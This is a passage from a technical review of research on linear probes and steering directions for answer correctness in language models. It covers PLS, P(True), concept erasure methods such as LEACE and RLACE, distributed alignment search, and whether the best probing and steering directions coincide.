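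A comparison with the model's own judgement fits this explanation. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "Yes" when asked whether an answer is correct. On supplied CommonsenseQA answers, Qwen2-7B's P(True) has an AUC of 0.925, compared with 0.914 for the PLS centroid rule. P(True) is close to PLS but lower on SciQ (0.952 compared with 0.967) and FEVER (0.931 compared with 0.963). On these datasets, a direction that only tracked the model's judgement could do about as well as the PLS probe.

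On TruthfulQA, by contrast, P(True) has an AUC of 0.477 (0.64 in another of the study's tables), while the centroid rule reaches 0.929. The PLS direction must contain something that P(True) misses. This could be a representation of truth that doesn't reach the model's output. It could also be something that popular misconceptions have in common, such as familiar phrasing, since they make up most of TruthfulQA's wrong answers. P(True)'s low AUC doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

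### Controls for length and wording

Cho and colleagues ruled out answer length as the main explanation for their probe's performance on TruthfulQA. A probe given only the length has an AUC of 0.54, and balancing the lengths of correct and incorrect answers lowers the activation probe's performance by 1.3%. The overall size, average value and sparsity of the activations correlate weakly with the label, at less than 0.15. These controls don't cover HaluEval, where a surface cue seems more likely.

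The paraphrase control is much weaker than its name suggests, because the new versions only add a stock phrase before the same answer. A probe that detects hedging, specificity or a typical misconception phrase would find the same words in all five versions. The test can show that the probe isn't very sensitive to how a sentence opens, but such sensitivity was unlikely to explain the probe's success anyway.

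As part of this control, Cho and colleagues also compare variances within the PLS subspace. Answers with different correctness labels vary 17.4 times as much as versions of the same answer, which they take as evidence that correctness dominates. However, PLS fits this subspace to separate the labels. Different answers also differ in content, length and topic, while versions of one answer differ only in their first few words, so almost any direction that responds to an answer's content would show a large ratio.

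Another of their analyses points to differences in style. They applied a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into thousands of more interpretable features, to a middle layer of GPT-2. The features most associated with incorrect answers included hedging, uncertainty markers and abstract concepts, while those associated with correct answers included names, numbers and specific facts. The correlations were weak, at most 0.24, but PLS can combine many weak correlations.

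A stronger control would be to rewrite the answers themselves, for example by stating misconceptions in precise, numerical language and correct answers in vague language. Another test would be to negate statements, because adding "not" reverses a statement's truth while changing few words. Cho and colleagues list negation among the cases they didn't address. A classifier trained only on the answer text, like the one that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained on questions, would show how well the wording alone predicts correctness.

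### Steering

Interventions can test whether shifting activations along a direction changes what the model does. Cho and colleagues steered models by adding a multiple of the correctness direction to every token's activation at one layer while the model wrote its answer. They fitted the direction on 200 TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the other 617. The largest vector they added was about a quarter as long as an average activation.

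On Qwen2-7B, the error rate was 0.56 without steering. It fell to 0.52 with the strongest push towards "correct" and rose to 0.61 with the strongest push the other way, a swing of 9.1 percentage points. The table lists the swing for six models and for two control directions.

| Model | Correctness direction | Random direction | Orthogonal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 9.1 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
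| Qwen2-1.5B | 9.1 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.0 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3 | −1.9 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.4 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.8 | −3.1 | −4.5 |

The first three effects are convincingly larger than zero, while those for the last three models are within two standard errors of zero. With 617 questions at each end, the standard error of a difference between two error rates is about 2.8 points if the two sets of answers are independent. Both ends use the same questions, so a paired test might be more sensitive. For Gemma-2-2B, the correctness direction changes the error rate less than the orthogonal control does.

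The two controls are also nearly the same vector. Cho and colleagues define the orthogonal control as the random direction minus its component along the correctness direction. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is already almost perpendicular to the correctness direction, so removing that component changes very little. Each model therefore effectively has one control. Repeating the experiment with 50 random directions would show how unusual a swing of 9 points is.

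The grading is a bigger problem, because an answer counted as correct if it shared more words with TruthfulQA's correct answers than with its incorrect ones. This keyword method had disagreed with the model-based judge. If the direction includes the style of TruthfulQA's correct answers, steering along it will make the output use more words from those answers, and the measured error rate will fall even if the content is no more accurate. A human judge could check a sample of the steered answers for accuracy.

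The experiment shows that the direction affects the output of at least three models. It doesn't show whether the models use this direction to distinguish true from false when nobody intervenes, or how many dimensions that would involve. The paper also describes the vector inconsistently, as the weights of a probe in the main text and as a PLS direction for the five additional models in the appendix.

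### Why removing one direction defeats every linear probe

Erasure tests a direction by removing it and checking whether a probe can still detect correctness. Cho and colleagues used RLACE, an adversarial method that searches for the projection that most reduces the performance of linear probes. In all five models they tested, the AUC fell from 0.77–0.94 to 0.48–0.51. They conclude that the subspace is necessary for detection, but acknowledge that the test can't show how many dimensions correctness occupies.

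For a binary label, removing one direction is always enough to eliminate the covariance between the activations and the label. Let g be the difference between the class means. Removing the component along g from every activation gives the two classes the same mean, which makes the covariance zero in every dimension. Any linear score w·h + b then has the same average for correct and incorrect answers.

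Logistic regression can't separate the classes using what is left. Its loss is a convex function of the score, so the average loss within a class is at least as large as the loss at the class's average score. Both classes have the same average score, so for any w, giving every answer that score yields a loss at least as low. The best linear probe is therefore a constant, and its AUC is 0.5. A nonlinear classifier might still separate the classes if they differ in spread or shape.

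Two methods from 2023 use this fact directly. Spectral attribute removal, by Shao and colleagues, finds the directions of largest covariance between activations and labels and projects them out. With one binary label there is only one such direction, the first PLS weight vector w1, and the edited activation is

h* = h − (w1·h)w1.

LEACE, or least-squares concept erasure, by Belrose and colleagues, makes the smallest average squared change that brings the covariance to zero. For a binary label it gives

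h* = h − [v·(h − m) / (v·g)] g,

where m is the average activation and v = C⁻¹g is the LDA direction, with C the overall covariance matrix. LEACE thus measures each activation along the LDA direction and subtracts along the difference of means.

In the earlier example with two features, the best linear rule is x1 − 0.8x2, and the class means differ only in x1. Spectral removal sets x1 to zero, which moves the activations by an average squared distance of 2. LEACE replaces x1 with 0.8x2, which moves them by an average squared distance of 1.36. Both methods make the class means equal.

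This example also shows how a single difference in means can produce both a component sweep that peaks at three components and complete erasure with one direction. Adding x2 raised the AUC from 0.921 to 0.991, but only by cancelling noise in x1. Once x1 is removed, x2 alone has an AUC of 0.5. Later PLS components are likewise useless without the first because their weight vectors are orthogonal to the difference of means.

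Removing the direction of a good probe doesn't work as well. If we project out (1, −0.8), the direction of the best rule, a probe on what remains still has an AUC of about 0.75, because the class means still differ. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) removes probe directions one after another. After 32 rounds, Cho and colleagues still found AUCs of 0.58 for GPT-2 and 0.75 for Qwen2-7B. They consider the gradual decline consistent with a signal concentrated in a few directions. A single difference in means can also produce a gradual decline if each probe direction is only partly aligned with that difference.

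Erasure works for any binary label, even one that plays no role in the model's behaviour. If a probe could detect whether an answer contains the letter "k", removing one direction would make that probe fail too. A more informative experiment would remove the correctness direction while the model is running and check whether its answers get worse.

### Distributed alignment search

Cho and colleagues base their claim about the number of causal dimensions on distributed alignment search. It learns k directions and swaps two examples' coordinates along them, leaving the rest of each activation unchanged. If the directions carry the relevant information, swapping these coordinates between a correct and an incorrect answer should flip both predictions.

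Researchers normally make the swap inside a running model, run the later layers, and check the model's output. In this study, the researchers make the swap in stored activations and check the prediction of a classifier trained on them, without running the language model.

Here "causal" means only that the swap changes the classifier's prediction, and any classifier depends on its input. If the classifier is linear with weights w, swapping the coordinates along the single direction w is always enough to exchange the two examples' scores exactly. We therefore can't use the result to bound the number of dimensions the model uses to produce its answers.

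The AUCs confirm that one dimension does nearly as well as several.

| Model | k = 1 | Best (k) | k = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.751 | 0.762 (5) | 0.735 |
| GPT-2-Large | 0.784 | 0.784 (1) | 0.750 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.943 | 0.944 (2 and 3) | 0.935 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.924 | 0.927 (3) | 0.906 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.909 | 0.916 (3) | 0.894 |

The best k improves on a single dimension by at most 0.011, and the published table gives no standard deviations. The decline at k = 32 could come from overfitting, as in the PLS sweep. Testing the claim that at most five dimensions carry the causal effect therefore requires swapping coordinates in the running model. Only one of the three interventions, steering, changed a language model's output.

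### Earlier edits along PLS directions

Two years earlier, Heinzerling and Inui had used PLS to edit a running model's activations, but for numeric properties such as birth year and elevation rather than correctness. For each property, they fitted PLS to Llama 2's activations for 1,000 people or places. For 100 new entities, they then added multiples of one component's direction to the activations around the entity's name and recorded the model's answers.

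Unedited, Llama 2 13B correctly gives Karl Popper's birth year as 1902. Pushing the activations along the first PLS component changed the answer to 1941 at one end of the range and 1815 at the other, but the progression was uneven, with 1619 appearing partway down. The rank correlation between the size of the push and the answer was 0.91 for the first component, 0.98 for the fifth and 0.39 for the sixth. The order in which PLS extracts components is therefore a poor guide to which one steers best.

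The edits also affected properties they weren't meant to change. The average rank correlation was 0.85 for the intended property and 0.58 for others in the 13-billion-parameter model, and 0.65 and 0.53 in the 7-billion-parameter model. Some of these side effects are reasonable, since changing a birth year should also change the likely year of death. But Heinzerling and Inui suspect that the smaller model's directions mostly encode general magnitude.

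*大規模言語モデルにおいて数値属性間で共有されるスケーリングベクトルの解析とその応用* (峰岸, 高木 et al., 2025), a Japanese paper on shared "scaling vectors", provides more evidence for this in Llama 3.1 8B. PLS fitted only on other properties could rank people by birth year and places by area. The properties that predicted each other best also interfered with each other most when edited.

In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) used PLS directions to change models' answers to comparison questions, such as whether one footballer was born before another. They added the first component's direction to the activations at the second person's name in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. This flipped more yes/no answers than adding a random direction did, but only in roughly the first half of the layers. The gap was narrow for latitude comparisons, which the unedited Llama 3 8B answered correctly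 only 56% of the time. They counted any changed answer. Making the second person younger should change "no" to "yes" but not the reverse, so counting only the expected flips would have been a stricter test.

These studies are easier to score than the correctness experiments because a program can read a number from the output without judging whether a sentence is true. Their questions about other properties also reveal side effects. A study of correctness could check for side effects by measuring whether steering changes answer length, the amount of hedging or the number of refusals.

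### Reading a signal and carrying it

The best direction for detecting a property can differ from the direction along which the activations change with it, because a probe's weights extract the signal partly by cancelling noise. Haufe and colleagues explained this in 2014 for linear models of brain recordings. The direction along which the activations vary with the extracted signal is proportional to Cw, where C is the covariance matrix of the activations and w is the vector of probe weights.

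In the two-feature example, the best weights are (1, −0.8). Multiplying them by the overall covariance matrix gives the pattern (1.36, 0), which points along the difference of means. The second feature has a large weight but a zero entry in the pattern, because its mean doesn't differ between correct and incorrect answers. The same is true of any LDA direction C⁻¹g, since multiplying by C cancels the inverse and leaves g.

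PLS computes both kinds of vector. Multiplying an activation by a column r of R gives a component's score, and the loading p = X'Xr / (t't) is the corresponding pattern. Minegishi and colleagues used loadings as their edit directions, apparently because loadings relate the scores back to the activations. A loading can still contain confounds. In the example, p1 is (1, 0.4), so it includes the noise that x2 shares with the first score.

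Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested how much this distinction matters in practice. They constructed a series of directions

wλ ∝ (V + λI)⁻¹g,

where V is the within-class covariance matrix and I the identity matrix. This is LDA with shrinkage, so the direction approaches the difference of means as λ grows. They measured λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension.

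They used each direction both as a probe and for steering in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. To compare directions fairly, they adjusted the steering strength until each direction changed the model's next-word predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. For truthfulness, they measured how much steering widened the gap in log-probability between the true answer and the best false one, which requires no judge. For sentiment, they measured the shift from negative to positive words.

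Probing worked best near λ = τ, with AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. Steering worked best at larger λ, between 10τ and 316τ, where the direction is much closer to the difference of means. The table gives the steering effect relative to that of the difference of means.

| Concept | Model | λ = τ | λ = 10τ | λ = 100τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.21 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
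| Truthfulness | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.12 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma-3-12B | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.76 | 1.21 | 1.29 |
| Sentiment | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.79 | 1.42 | 1.51 |
| Sentiment | Gemma-3-12B | 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.16 |

For truthfulness in the Llama and Qwen models, the best probe steers only about a quarter as well as the difference of means. Sadeghi and Becker explain most of this gap by assuming that only the part of a push along the difference of means affects the answer, so a direction's effect depends on its cosine with that difference. Directions at the probe end have cosines of only 0.25 to 0.46. Pushes along them can be 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong before they disturb unrelated text as much as the difference of means does, which is too little to make up for the low cosines. This calculation predicts where steering works best in all six cases.

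The advantage of intermediate directions for sentiment is less reliable, because it disappeared in two of the three models when the probe and the steering experiment used the same texts. The gap between the best probe and the best steering direction remained in every case. The truthfulness directions were found and tested on TruthfulQA, so this experiment has the same problem with style as the others.

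These results suggest choosing the number of PLS components, K, separately for prediction and steering. The PLS direction moves away from the difference of means as K increases, so the K with the highest AUC may produce a poor steering vector. If Cho and colleagues steered with probe weights, as their main text describes, steering with the difference of means might have had a larger effect.

The distinction also matters for moving directions between models. Cho and colleagues found that a GPT-2 probe had an AUC of 0.59 on GPT-2-Medium, and that transfer between GPT-2 and Qwen2-7B gave 0.44 to 0.48. They conclude that models share only the general form of the representation. Sadeghi and Becker first learned a linear map between each pair of models from 12,800 neutral texts. A probe mapped this way kept 81–91% of the target probe's above-chance AUC. The difference of means kept 44–93% of its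 steering effect, a smaller share than the probe kept in 11 of 12 comparisons. Poor direct transfer may therefore reflect differences in the models' coordinates more than differences in what they represent.

In a further experiment by Sadeghi and Becker, steering reduced errors mainly because the models answered fewer questions, so a lower error rate after steering can be misleading. They steered the same models towards "unknown" on 4,000 trivia questions from PopQA, where the models could decline to answer. Refusals rose by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions where a model's wrong answers were inconsistent when it was asked again, but by only 2 to 5 points where it consistently repeated the same wrong answer. Where a correct answer had appeared among repeated attempts, steering produced it in 3–11% of cases, about as often as a random push did.
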